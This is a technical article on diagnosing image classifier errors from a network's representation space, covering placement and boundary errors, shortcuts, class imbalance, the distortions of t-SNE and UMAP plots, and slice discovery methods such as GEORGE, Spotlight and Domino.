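# Diagnosing classifier errors from the representation space: class imbalance, shortcuts and shape confusions

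## What does it mean for a misclassified image to sit outside its class cluster?

An image classifier is a program that gives each image one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "bird". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the image through layers of arithmetic with settings learned from labelled examples. By the last layers, the network has turned the image into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the final step uses that vector to pick a label. Images of the same class tend to produce similar vectors and form a cluster. Misclassified images often fall outside the cluster of their own class, and where they fall can offer a clue to why the classifier failed.

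Goldfarb (2018), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks Using Topological Data Analysis*, looked for clues to the errors of VGG16, a sixteen-layer network trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Topological data analysis is a family of methods for summarising the shape of a cloud of points. Goldfarb used one called Mapper, which cuts the cloud into overlapping slices, clusters the points within each slice, draws each cluster as a node and links two nodes when they share a point. On a map of 2,000 images, the pictures from classes that VGG16 handled badly gathered in roughly four regions. The first held pictures with cluttered or unusual backgrounds. The second held pictures with shiny objects and glare, including a radio that VGG16 had labelled a car fender. The third was in large part chameleons that it had labelled green lizards, and the fourth held shadowy pictures with little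 colour. Goldfarb suggested that glare was rare in the training set and that few training pictures showed chameleons against green backgrounds.

That map is weaker evidence than it looks. Goldfarb built it from raw pixels and added to each image a flag for whether its class was "problematic" (at least three test images, under 40% of them correct), which helps to pull the flagged images together. When Goldfarb instead used VGG16's activations on 5,000 pictures of cats and dogs, the errors formed one dense area. It included caged cougars and panthers that VGG16 had labelled as chimpanzees and other apes. Goldfarb guessed that the training set held many chimpanzees in zoos, and a heat map of one cougar picture showed the strongest activations on the cage. Goldfarb proposed adding caged cats to the training set but did not try it.

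In *Fibres of Failure*, Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018) used a network's activations to group its errors, then tried to correct them. The network read handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, which fell to about 40% when they flipped pixels at random. Mapper produced around 40 groups of errors, but they had given it each image's true digit, so part of the separation came from the labels. They then trained simple classifiers to recognise each group and override the network, which raised accuracy on freshly corrupted images from 41% to 60%. Those images were new corruptions of the same handwritten digits used to find the groups, so the gain on unseen handwriting would probably be smaller.

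### From image to vector to score

The space of vectors that a network computes at a given layer is its representation space. For diagnosing errors the most useful layer is usually the last one before the label, because only one simple operation follows it. That operation is the classifier head, a linear layer that turns the vector into one score per class. Write z for the image's vector. For each class c the head holds a weight vector w_c and a single number b_c, the bias, and computes

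s_c = w_c · z + b_c

The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so it is large when z points the same way as w_c. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

The class mean is the average vector of a class's training images, and the class cluster is the region around it where most of the class's images lie. A cluster has no sharp edge, so "outside" needs a rule. Distance from the class's own mean is a poor rule. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, studied the 1,000 ImageNet classes in the representation space of DINOv3, a large vision network trained without labels. They classified each image by comparing its vector with the class means. Among 89 classes whose images spread around their mean by almost the same amount, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%.

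Errors depended on the direction of each image's offset from its class mean. Avidan and colleagues rotated all the offsets in a class by the same random rotation. This kept every image at the same distance from its mean but removed any tendency to lie towards another class. Average accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an image can lie far from its class mean without approaching another class, and so still get the right label. It is therefore more useful to compare the image's distance from its own class mean with its distances from the other class means.

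Distance from the ordinary images of a class still carries some information, because the scores depend on only part of an image's position. If every weight vector had a zero in the same coordinate, an image could lie far out along that coordinate without any change in its scores. Shin and Kim (2026) used a related idea to detect confident errors in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. Their detector measures how far a vector lies from its neighbours in a class, ignoring the main directions of variation, and combines that distance with the head's confidence.

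### Placement errors and boundary errors

Suppose a network produces vectors with only two coordinates and knows two classes. The horse mean is (4, 0) and the bird mean is (0, 4). The head has w_horse = (1, 0) and w_bird = (0, 1), so with both biases at zero the horse score is the first coordinate and the bird score is the second. Two pictures of horses go wrong:

| Horse at | Bias for bird | Distance to horse mean | Distance to bird mean | Horse score | Bird score | Label |
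|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0 | 4.24 | 1.41 | 1 | 3 | bird |
| (3, 2.5) | 0 | 2.69 | 3.35 | 3 | 2.5 | horse |
| (3, 2.5) | +1 | 2.69 | 3.35 | 3 | 3.5 | bird |

The horse at (1, 3) lies among the birds. This is a placement error, which means the vector is nearer to another class's cluster than to its own. The horse at (3, 2.5) lies nearer the horses, and the head labels it correctly until the bird class receives a bias of +1. With that bias, it becomes a boundary error, which means the vector is nearest to its own cluster but the head scores another class higher.

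The squared distance from z to a class mean μ_c is |z|² − 2μ_c · z + |μ_c|². The term |z|² is the same for every class, so the nearest mean belongs to the class with the largest μ_c · z − |μ_c|²/2. A linear head with weights μ_c and biases −|μ_c|²/2 computes exactly this score, so it never makes a boundary error. The zero-bias head in the example gives the same classifications, because its weights are the means divided by four and the two means have equal length. Adding 1 to the bird score moves the border, and horses between the old border and the new one are classified as birds. Lengthening the bird weight vector has a similar effect. With w_bird = (0, 1.3), the second horse scores 3.25 for bird and 3 for horse.

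A confusion matrix, the usual summary of a classifier's mistakes, doesn't show this difference. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the images with that combination. Both horses land in the same cell, "horse, labelled bird". The matrix is useful for finding which classes to examine. In *AgriPath* (2026), a comparison of crop disease classifiers, it showed that one network did worst on common rust in corn and mostly mistook it for a leaf spot disease. *AgriPath* tentatively suggests, based on a photograph, that the network relied too heavily on the shape and texture of the lesions.

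How common boundary errors are depends on the training. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image collections with equal numbers of images per class, and kept training after the networks had learned nearly all the training labels. The share of test images for which the head and the nearest-mean rule gave different answers shrank towards zero. Many test errors remained (one ImageNet network finished at 64% accuracy), and any error where the two give the same answer must be a placement error. For classes of unequal size, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, found that ordinary training produces longer weight vectors for classes with more training images, which favours common classes in the way the longer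 bird vector favoured the bird class.

### Why the two errors need different repairs

A boundary error leaves the vector where it should be, so changing the head is enough to fix it. In the example, removing the bias corrects the second horse's label. Kang and colleagues froze the rest of the network and retrained only the head, sampling every class equally often, and got strong results on datasets with very unequal class sizes. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reports a more extreme case in networks that learn several tasks in turn. After later training, a network scored 0% on its first task, as if it had lost the task completely. A new head on the same frozen network brought accuracy back to 41.5%, about three quarters of the original 54.8%.

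Changing the bias does not help much with a placement error. To label the horse at (1, 3) correctly, the horse class would need a bias above 2. But with a bias of 2.5, a bird at (1, 2.5), close to the bird mean, would score 3.5 for horse and 2.5 for bird, and so be labeled a horse. Correcting horses this way risks mislabeling birds. Fixing a placement error normally requires changing the training images or the features that the network extracts from them.

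"Normally" is needed because a head can do more than shift its bias. For example, we could add a third coordinate that is 0.5 for every horse and −0.5 for every bird. The misplaced horse, now at (1, 3, 0.5), is still much nearer the bird mean. But a head that gives the third coordinate a weight of 10 for horse and −10 for bird scores the image 6 for horse and −2 for bird, and so classifies it correctly. The third coordinate separates the classes, but its values are too small to affect the distances much. Avidan and colleagues found that, across 15 vision networks, a trained linear classifier beat comparison with the class means by 4.7 percentage points on average, which gives a rough idea of how much this matters in practice.

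So it makes sense to run a second test alongside the distance measurements. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) describes one for networks that many devices train jointly on differing data. It involves freezing the network, training a new linear classifier (a linear probe) on its vectors, and comparing the probe's accuracy with that of the existing head. If the probe succeeds where the head fails, the vectors still hold the class information and the head is using it badly. The probe can also correct some placement errors, so the two tests will sometimes disagree. When they do, the probe is the better guide to whether retraining the head will work.

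### Imbalance, shortcuts and shape confusions

Class imbalance is a large difference in the number of training examples between classes. A classifier trained on ten thousand photographs of dogs and fifty of foxes will tend to label foxes as dogs. In one dataset that Kang and colleagues used, the largest class has 1,280 training images and the smallest has 5.

A shortcut is a feature the classifier relies on that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. If nearly every training photograph of a horse shows grass, a network can learn to rely on the grass and misclassify a horse on sand. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023) cites a medical example in which researchers clustered the vectors of chest X-rays. Among the patients with a collapsed lung, they found a large cluster with chest drains. Doctors insert these tubes to treat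 the condition, so a model that merely detects them is useless for diagnosis.

In a shape confusion, the classifier mixes up two classes because their outlines or parts look alike, as a ladle looks like a spoon. This can happen even when both classes have plenty of training examples. In *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025), a network trained on about 6,000 examples of each handwritten digit still misclassified 54 eights as nines.

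### From position to cause to repair

Diagnosing an error from the representation space takes two inferences, one from the error's position to its cause and another from the cause to a repair. The first is reasonable to attempt because, as Nguyen and Kornblith note, images that look alike or mean similar things tend to lie close together whatever their labels. A misplaced image has therefore probably landed near images that share something with it. There are also few candidates to consider, since Avidan and colleagues found that for a typical ImageNet class, a single rival class was the strongest competitor for more than half of the images.

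But the neighbours do not directly show which feature they share. The main rivals of "leopard" in that study included the jaguar and the cheetah, which is equally consistent with a shape confusion and with reliance on spotted fur. The rivals of "flute" included other wind instruments and also "stage". A stage looks nothing like a flute but often appears in the same photograph, which at least suggests that the classifier uses the background as a shortcut.

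Sometimes an image sits outside the cluster of its labelled class because the label is wrong and the network has represented the image well. In *Topological structure of complex predictions*, Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022) mapped a network's predictions on ten ImageNet classes and found a group of images labelled "cassette player" that actually showed cars. They suspect that the images came from sale listings that mentioned a cassette player. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), which presents a tool for viewing activations, reports a similar case, in which a separate cluster within the class "tiger cat" consisted of mislabelled tigers.

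An image's position also depends on the network. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) compares the nearest neighbours of the same images in three pretrained networks. Linear probes on all three networks were correct for 24.1% of the images where the networks shared under 10% of the 50 nearest neighbours, and for 68.3% where they shared at least 40%. The images most in need of a diagnosis are therefore often the ones whose neighbours change from one network to the next. Nguyen and Kornblith found that the assignment of images to clusters was highly inconsistent even between training runs with the same network design, data and loss function.

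A repair based on a diagnosis can fail even when the diagnosis is right. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, tested a rule that chooses which layers of a network to retrain by using the gradients (the training signal) that misclassified images produce in each layer. An earlier version of the paper had reported that the rule worked. But when Pasichnyk tried all 35 ways of choosing three layer groups out of seven, the rule's choice came 11th, no better than a random pick. The gradients were more useful as a warning, since retraining the layers ranked lowest reliably did the most harm.

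## How are misplaced images measured and displayed?

A horse among the birds is easy to see in a space with two coordinates, but a real network's vectors have too many coordinates to plot directly. Researchers can project the vectors onto two dimensions and plot them, which is the more popular method, or compute measurements for each image in the full space, which gives better evidence.

### Distances to the class means

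The simplest measure is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from an image's vector z to each class mean, |z − μ_c|. Subtracting the distance to the nearest other mean from the distance to the image's own mean gives a single number:

m(z) = |z − μ_y| − min |z − μ_c|, with the minimum taken over all classes c other than the true class y

A positive m(z) is a placement error. The horse at (1, 3) from the earlier example has m = 4.24 − 1.41 = 2.83, and the horse at (3, 2.5) has m = 2.69 − 3.35 = −0.66. This measure works badly when a class has two separate clusters, because the mean lies between them, where the class may have no images.

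Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores lengths:

cos(z, μ_c) = (z · μ_c) / (|z| |μ_c|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The class mean with the highest cosine similarity to an image is not always the nearest one. Suppose the bird mean were (0, 2) instead of (0, 4). An image at (1.2, 1) would be nearer to the bird mean (distance 1.56, against 2.97 for the horse mean), but its cosine similarity would be higher with the horse mean (0.77, against 0.64 for the bird mean).

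Whether cosine or distance is better depends on what a vector's length means in the network. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (Hoyt and Owen, 2021) found that in later layers each class forms a shape like a comet, pointing away from a core that all the classes share. In one of the paper's two networks, the tails of different classes overlapped near the core for test images but not for training images. A short vector there suggests that the image's class is uncertain, but cosine discards length. Cosine also depends on where the origin is, so subtracting the overall mean from every vector changes the cosines but not the distances.

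Mahalanobis distance takes the shape of the cluster into account:

d_M(z, c) = √( (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c) )

Σ_c is the covariance matrix of the class. It describes how much the class's vectors vary along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. The formula uses it to measure distance in units of the class's spread. If horse vectors have a standard deviation of 2 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second, with no correlation, then a horse 2 units from the mean along the first coordinate has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is ordinary, while a horse 2 units from the mean along the second has a distance of 4, which is very unusual.

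Σ_c is hard to estimate. In a space of 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million separate entries, and the matrix estimated from a class's images has no inverse unless the class has more than 4,096 images. ImageNet classes have about 1,300 at most. The usual solution is to use a single matrix pooled over all classes, which ignores differences in shape between them. Separate matrices can also make a class with a very wide spread seem close to every image, because the formula divides by that spread.

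High-dimensional distances also tend to be similar, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of plotting methods. A raw distance therefore means little until we compare it with the distances of correctly classified images from the same class.

### Counting neighbours

Another option is to find the k training images nearest to z and compute the share that have its label:

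s_k(z) = (number of the k nearest training images with label y) / k

Take the horse at (1, 3) again, and suppose these are the nearest training images:

| Training image | Label | Distance to (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 3.5) | bird | 0.71 |
| (1.5, 2.4) | horse | 0.78 |
| (0, 3) | bird | 1.00 |
| (2, 2.5) | horse | 1.12 |
| (1, 4.2) | bird | 1.20 |

The share depends on k. It is 2/5, or 0.4, with k = 5, 1/3 with k = 3, and 0 with k = 1. Judged by the class means, this horse is firmly among the birds, but its five nearest neighbours include two other horses, perhaps because some horses form a small cluster of their own.

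The share doesn't measure how far away the neighbours are. A picture of something new still has five nearest neighbours, and all five may be horses. The share also depends on class size, since a class with only 5 training images cannot have a share above a half when k = 10.

A less obvious problem is that one image near the centre of the data can be the nearest neighbour of most of the others. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 1 along each of 2,000 dimensions. Two random images of the class are then about √4000 ≈ 63 apart, but each is only about √2000 ≈ 45 from the centre. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) placed a point at the mean of 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and it became the nearest neighbour of most of them. Real data vary strongly in fewer directions, so the effect is usually weaker, but counting how often each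 training image is a neighbour is still worthwhile.

Diagnosis should use images that the network did not train on, because training images can look perfectly separated in a layer where new images still overlap. Hoyt and Owen trained linear classifiers on successive layers of a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on training images reached 100% by layer 18, while accuracy on test images kept rising until layer 30.

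### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a flat map

Most published pictures of a representation space come from one of two methods, t-SNE (2008) or UMAP (2018). Both place similar images close together on the page. t-SNE works as follows:

1. For each image i, it gives every other image j the weight exp(−|x_i − x_j|² / 2σ_i²), then divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1.
2. It chooses σ_i separately for each image, so that the weights always spread over roughly the same number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity.
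3. It averages the two weights for each pair (i's weight for j and j's for i) and rescales them to get a similarity P_ij.
4. It places a point y_i on the page for each image and computes a similarity Q_ij between points, proportional to 1 / (1 + |y_i − y_j|²).
5. It moves the points, a little at a time, to reduce the sum of P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij) over all pairs.

The sum in step 5 grows quickly when two close neighbours land far apart on the page, but much less when two unrelated images land close together. It hardly depends on whether two unrelated clusters are 10 or 20 centimetres apart. UMAP links each image to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, then pulls linked points together and pushes others apart. De Bodt and colleagues describe t-SNE the same way, as a balance of pulls and pushes. UMAP's pull is stronger than t-SNE's, which gives tighter clusters.

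De Bodt and colleagues compared six plotting methods on four datasets of texts, cells and human genomes. They counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours in the full space were still among its ten nearest in the plot. t-SNE kept the most neighbours. Principal component analysis (PCA), which plots the data along the directions in which they vary most, was among the best at preserving distances overall.

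### What the plots distort

**Distances between clusters.** A t-SNE plot stays the same if we add a constant C to every squared distance. This multiplies all of image i's weights in step 1 by exp(−C / 2σ_i²), and dividing by their total cancels that factor. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between images of the same class and 4 between images of different classes, so images of different classes are twice as far apart. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 104, and the plot doesn't change even though the distances now differ by only 1.5%.

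Bergam and colleagues used this to prove that any clustered t-SNE plot could also have come from data whose clusters hardly separate. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which for each point is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the closest other cluster. They showed that data with a score arbitrarily close to 0 can produce a plot with a perfect score of 1.

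Adding a constant leaves the order of every point's neighbours unchanged, so a t-SNE plot can still be a fair guide to which images are neighbours, even though it can't show how far apart the classes are. This insensitivity to an added constant may even help, since some kinds of noise add a similar amount to every distance.

Step 2 distorts **cluster size**. t-SNE picks a small σ_i for points in a tight cluster and a large σ_i for points in a loose one, so the two clusters can look about equally dense on the page. A class with varied images may therefore look as compact as a class with nearly identical ones.

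**Outliers.** The weights in step 1 add up to 1 even for an image that is far from all the others, so t-SNE pulls that image towards them. Bergam and colleagues proved that, with many points, no finished t-SNE plot can separate one point from the rest by more than about 3.3 times their diameter. In practice, the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times the diameter. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the legitimate transactions.

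A t-SNE plot can make an ambiguous image look clear-cut, which may be the most serious distortion for diagnosing errors. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) moved a point in small steps from the centre of one cluster to the centre of an overlapping one. On the t-SNE plot, the point jumped from one cluster to the other 47 to 48% of the way along. An image halfway between cat and dog will therefore tend to appear inside one of the two clusters.

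They found the same thing with real images, using the vectors that a network trained on CIFAR-10 produced for the dataset's test images and for photographs of textures, which belong to none of its classes. t-SNE placed some of the textures inside the clusters for deer, trucks and cars, although in the full space these images looked like a mixture of both sources. As a remedy, they compute how far each plotted point moves when its input changes moderately. In three clusters, this score ranked a texture above an ordinary image about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

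**Settings and seed.** A low perplexity splits clusters into small groups that do not exist in the data. The random seed can also change the picture. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports repeated UMAP runs on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 per dataset, all with default settings. Some datasets gave nearly the same picture every time, but on others the number of visible clusters and the outliers changed from run to run.

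Repeating the plot is therefore sensible, but a pattern that appears in every run may still be spurious. Points from a single featureless cloud gave an almost identical plot each time, with the same false dense and sparse patches. Adding 1% to 5% random noise to the data before each run, and taking the median position of each point, reduced such patterns without much loss of quality.

### How often researchers misread them

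*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis tools. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. Researchers mostly chose suitable methods for finding neighbours and clusters, but they often also used t-SNE and UMAP to judge distances, density and class separation, which neither method shows reliably. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. In interviews, some researchers described t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism" from reviewers. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found that researchers commonly interpret the distances between clusters in plots that do not preserve those distances.

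Many people plot a classifier's vectors to judge how well the classes separate. Jeon and colleagues recommend PCA for this, but a two-dimensional PCA plot can leave out most of the variation. In two of the datasets that de Bodt and colleagues plotted, the first two principal components covered less than 7% of it. Two classes can overlap completely on such a plot and still be far apart in other directions, so it seems better to measure separation in the full space.

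The two groups also disagree about outliers. Jeon and colleagues consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding them, partly because people did well at this task in an earlier user study. Bergam and colleagues call t-SNE the wrong tool for it. The second view is safer to act on when diagnosing errors because, although a point that stands apart in the plot may well be unusual, one inside a cluster may be just as unusual.

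### Checking a plotted outlier

De Bodt and colleagues advise against running any further analysis on two-dimensional coordinates, and they recommend testing whatever a plot suggests by independent means. For a single suspicious image, a workable rule is:

1. Compute m(z) and s_10(z) in the full space.
2. Compute s_10 for held-out images of the same class that the classifier gets right.
3. Call the image a placement error only if m(z) is positive. If m(z) is negative but s_10(z) is lower than for, say, 95% of the correct images, treat it as a borderline case or a possible member of a small sub-cluster. If neither holds, treat the outlier as an artefact of the plot.

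The 95% figure is a convention and can be changed. It is important to run the check on every misclassified image, because ambiguous ones tend to look well placed in a t-SNE plot.

*ChannelExplorer* gives an example of an artefact. One image appeared far from the rest of its class on the plot, but k-means clustering in the full space put it in the same cluster as the others. This is fairly weak evidence that the distance was an artefact, because k-means assigns every point to a cluster, however poorly it fits. The share of neighbours with the right label would be a stricter test.

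### The layer matters

These methods work at any layer, but their results can change from one layer to the next. Hoyt and Owen used t-SNE to plot test images at 16 layers of a 177-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. Up to layer 49, the bags formed two widely separated clusters, one of bags with a handle standing clear above them and the other of clutches and satchels. The clusters had connected by about layer 91 and seemed to have merged by layers 163 to 173. Training does not reward the network for distinguishing kinds of bag, so it is plausible that later layers treat them alike.

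Hoyt and Owen also measured the merger without t-SNE, which avoids the distortions described above. For each class, they found the direction in the full space along which its vectors vary most, and recorded each image's position along it. The bags formed two clear peaks by layer 27, and in the final layers the peaks nearly touched. The same measurement showed two peaks for sandals in the middle layers, where t-SNE had shown no clear division. Flat sandals were at one end of the scale and high-heeled ones at the other.

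The last layer is the natural place to see which class the classifier has placed an image in, but an earlier layer may better show what kind of image it is. If the classifier failed mainly on bags with handles, the last layer might give little sign that the misclassified images share this feature.

In *ChannelExplorer*, sub-clusters also revealed tigers labeled "tiger cat". The tool reduces each channel of a layer (a grid of activations for one feature) to a single number, then plots the resulting vectors with UMAP. With 50 images of the class, the split between cats and tigers appeared consistently across the last few blocks of the network. Some channels responded to only one of the two clusters, which is evidence for the split that does not depend on the plot.

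Wrong labels are only one source of sub-clusters, though. In the same network, the class "ox" split into musk oxen and bulls, and "bison" split into animals in cold and in hot surroundings. Someone has to look at the images to tell whether a sub-cluster comes from wrong labels or from differences like these. The plots also don't reliably show where in the network a confusion begins. When nine graduate students used the tool to trace confusing images back through the layers, their answers varied widely.

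### Confusions inside the network

One can also identify which classes a given layer mixes up, without mapping the images. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) present a method for this, called GRAPHIC, in *The Confusion is Real*. They applied it to a ResNet-50 network at intervals during its training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

The method first records the vectors that a hidden layer produces for the training images and trains a linear probe on 80% of them. It then runs the probe on the other 20% and on a separate validation set, and builds a confusion matrix from the predictions. The correct predictions are removed and the rest are drawn as a graph. Each class is a node, and the thickness of the arrow from class A to class B shows the share of A's images that the probe labels B. An algorithm then groups the classes that the probe confuses with one another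 more often than expected by chance.

The probe can learn from either the true labels or the labels that the full network predicts. With the true labels, its accuracy measures how well a straight boundary can separate the classes at that layer. With the predicted labels, its accuracy measures how well a straight boundary can already recover the network's final answers, including its mistakes, from that layer. Fröhlich and colleagues used the predicted labels to study confusions. Neither version proves that later layers use the information that the probe finds.

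In the second of the network's four main stages, the graph often had a strong arrow from "flatfish" to "man" but none back. A flat map could not show this, because the distance between two classes is the same in both directions. If the two classes simply looked alike, we would expect some confusion both ways. Fröhlich and colleagues found that many of the flatfish photographs show a man holding up his catch, whereas pictures of men rarely contain a flatfish.

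A one-way arrow can have other causes. The class it points to may attract errors of all kinds, as "sea" and "possum" did after the first round of training. Unequal class sizes could also cause one, but CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images in every class. The anglers are a convincing explanation, and other researchers had already noticed them in this dataset, but Fröhlich and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by cropping out the men and running the network again.

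They did run a test of that sort on another pair. The graph showed that the network often confused maples with oaks, and the maples in the dataset often had red or yellow leaves while most of the oaks were green. They recoloured the leaves in five images of each. The network then correctly classified one maple it had previously called an oak, and its probability for "oak" fell consistently across the recoloured oaks. The test used only ten images, but it gives stronger evidence of a cause than an arrow or a position on a map.

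## How are errors that share a cause grouped automatically?

Someone had to look at the maples and oaks to notice that leaf colour might explain the errors. That is practical for two classes, but not for thousands of errors across a whole dataset. Sorting the errors by loss (the number that training is meant to reduce, which is highest for confident mistakes) doesn't help much. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) listed the highest-loss images of an ImageNet classifier and found little structure. Many of the images had odd labels, such as "pizza" for a squirrel in a tree with a piece of pizza.

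An error slice is a set of images that share a describable attribute and that the classifier handles much worse than average. Slice discovery is the automatic search for error slices when nobody has labelled the attributes.

### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, defined the problem formally. The input is a trained classifier and a set of labelled images. Write S = 1 for images that have some hidden attribute and S = 0 for the rest. The attribute marks an error slice if

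accuracy on images with S = 1 < accuracy on images with S = 0 − ε

They set ε to 10 percentage points. The output is a set of slicing functions ψ_1, ψ_2 and so on, each of which takes an image and its label and returns 1 (in the slice) or 0 (not in it). The search succeeds if, for every true slice S_u, at least one function ψ_v satisfies

P(S_u = 1 | ψ_v = 1) > β

where β is a threshold that the user chooses. This condition rewards purity and ignores completeness. Suppose a classifier fails on horses on sand, and a function picks out 50 images, 45 of which are horses on sand. The function passes with β = 0.8 even if the dataset contains 500 such horses.

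The usual score, precision-at-10, is the share of the ten images most clearly in a discovered slice that also belong to the true slice. Researchers need to know the true slices to calculate it, so they usually plant them. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with three planted causes: a subclass that is rare in training, an attribute correlated with the label (a potential shortcut), and wrong labels concentrated in one subclass. The tests include no shape confusions, so they don't measure how well a method finds them.

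### GEORGE: clusters within each class

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) presented GEORGE, a method that looks for hidden subclasses. It takes one class's vectors from the last layer before the head, reduces their dimensions with UMAP and clusters them, choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score. It then splits the clusters further and discards any that look spurious. The further splitting is needed because standard clustering often missed small clusters, which were frequently the rare subclasses with the most errors.

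Searching the classifier's own space makes sense because the head receives only the vector. If two subclasses had identical distributions of vectors, the classifier would have to do equally well on both. A subclass with more errors must therefore lie further across the boundary, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the more separable the two subclasses are. However, they may not form two distinct clusters.

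The clusters captured most of the target group but often included many other images. In Waterbirds, a dataset where most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water, GEORGE reliably found a cluster that held over 90% of the water birds on land. But these birds made up only about 19% of the cluster, compared with 5% of the water bird class as a whole. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the cluster held 88% of the blond men, but they made up only 14% of its images.

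GEORGE did better on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign images contained a coloured patch, which made them easy to classify, and GEORGE separated these from the rest. In 70% of runs, it also split the images without patches. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had required a biopsy, compared with under 7% in each of the others. The classifier's AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one) was 0.957 overall but 0.875 when the benign images were limited to biopsied lesions.

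### Spotlight: dense regions of high loss

GEORGE divides up one class at a time, so it cannot find an error slice that spans several classes. Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, ignores class boundaries and searches the whole representation space for a region where the average loss is high. It gives each image a weight that falls with distance from a centre μ:

k_i = max(1 − τ|z_i − μ|², 0)

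where τ controls how narrow the region is. It then moves μ and changes τ to maximise the weighted average loss

Σ k_i ℓ_i / Σ k_i, subject to Σ k_i ≥ S

where ℓ_i is the loss of image i. Without the minimum size S, the region would shrink to the single worst image. For images, d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the dataset, because smaller regions showed no common theme and larger ones included too much. To find another region, the method lowers the losses of the images it has already covered and searches again.

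On a network that predicts perceived gender from photographs of faces, the first five regions Spotlight found contained mainly faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. GEORGE's three worst clusters on the same network each mixed camera angles, lighting and obstructions. On ImageNet, Spotlight found regions that crossed class boundaries, such as tools, dogs, and green plants, often with an animal hidden among the plants. GEORGE's clustering failed there because each class had only 50 images.

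The evidence for these results is weak because it relies on people recognising a theme in the images, and people can find themes in many sets of images. Spotlight has done badly in later tests with planted slices, plausibly because it searches for a single round region, while the images affected by one cause may spread in several directions. Loss also doesn't distinguish a horse labelled as a bird from a bird labelled as a horse.

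### Domino: a mixture over vector, label and prediction

Domino uses labels and predictions as well as vectors. It places the images in the representation space of CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each image comes from one of several slices. Each slice j has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of vectors, a distribution of true labels and a distribution of predicted labels. Domino adjusts these to maximise

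Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(z_i | S_j) · P(y_i | S_j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ

where z_i is the image's CLIP vector, y_i its true label and ŷ_i the classifier's prediction. The exponent γ sets the weight of the labels and predictions relative to the vector. Eyuboglu and colleagues use γ = 10.

The weight has to be this high for the label to have much effect on which slice an image is assigned to. Suppose 90% of the images in slice A are horses, against 50% in slice B. With γ = 1, a horse label multiplies the odds of slice A over slice B by 1.8. A difference of only 1.2 in squared Mahalanobis distance, in the vector term, would cancel this. Domino reduces long vectors to 128 dimensions, where the squared distance of a slice's own members from its mean has a standard deviation of 16, so the label would hardly matter. With γ = 10, the factor is 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357, and cancelling it would take a difference of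 about 12, so the label has a real effect but the vector can still outweigh it.

Domino starts with slices that each consist almost entirely of images from one cell of the confusion matrix. It fits 25 slices and returns those where the predicted labels differ most from the true ones. To describe a slice, it subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class from the average vector of the slice and then picks the phrase whose CLIP vector has the largest dot product with the result.

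Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the 1,235 cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the first phrase it returned was the slice's exact name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. That is impressive given that it chose from thousands of phrases, but most first phrases still missed the planted cause.

Eyuboglu and colleagues treated each cell of the confusion matrix as a slice, and this simple method beat Domino's mixture model on slices with a correlated attribute. If a classifier relies heavily on a shortcut, most of the errors in a cell may come from that one cause, so the cell is already close to a pure slice. Domino did better on rare subclasses and wrong labels.

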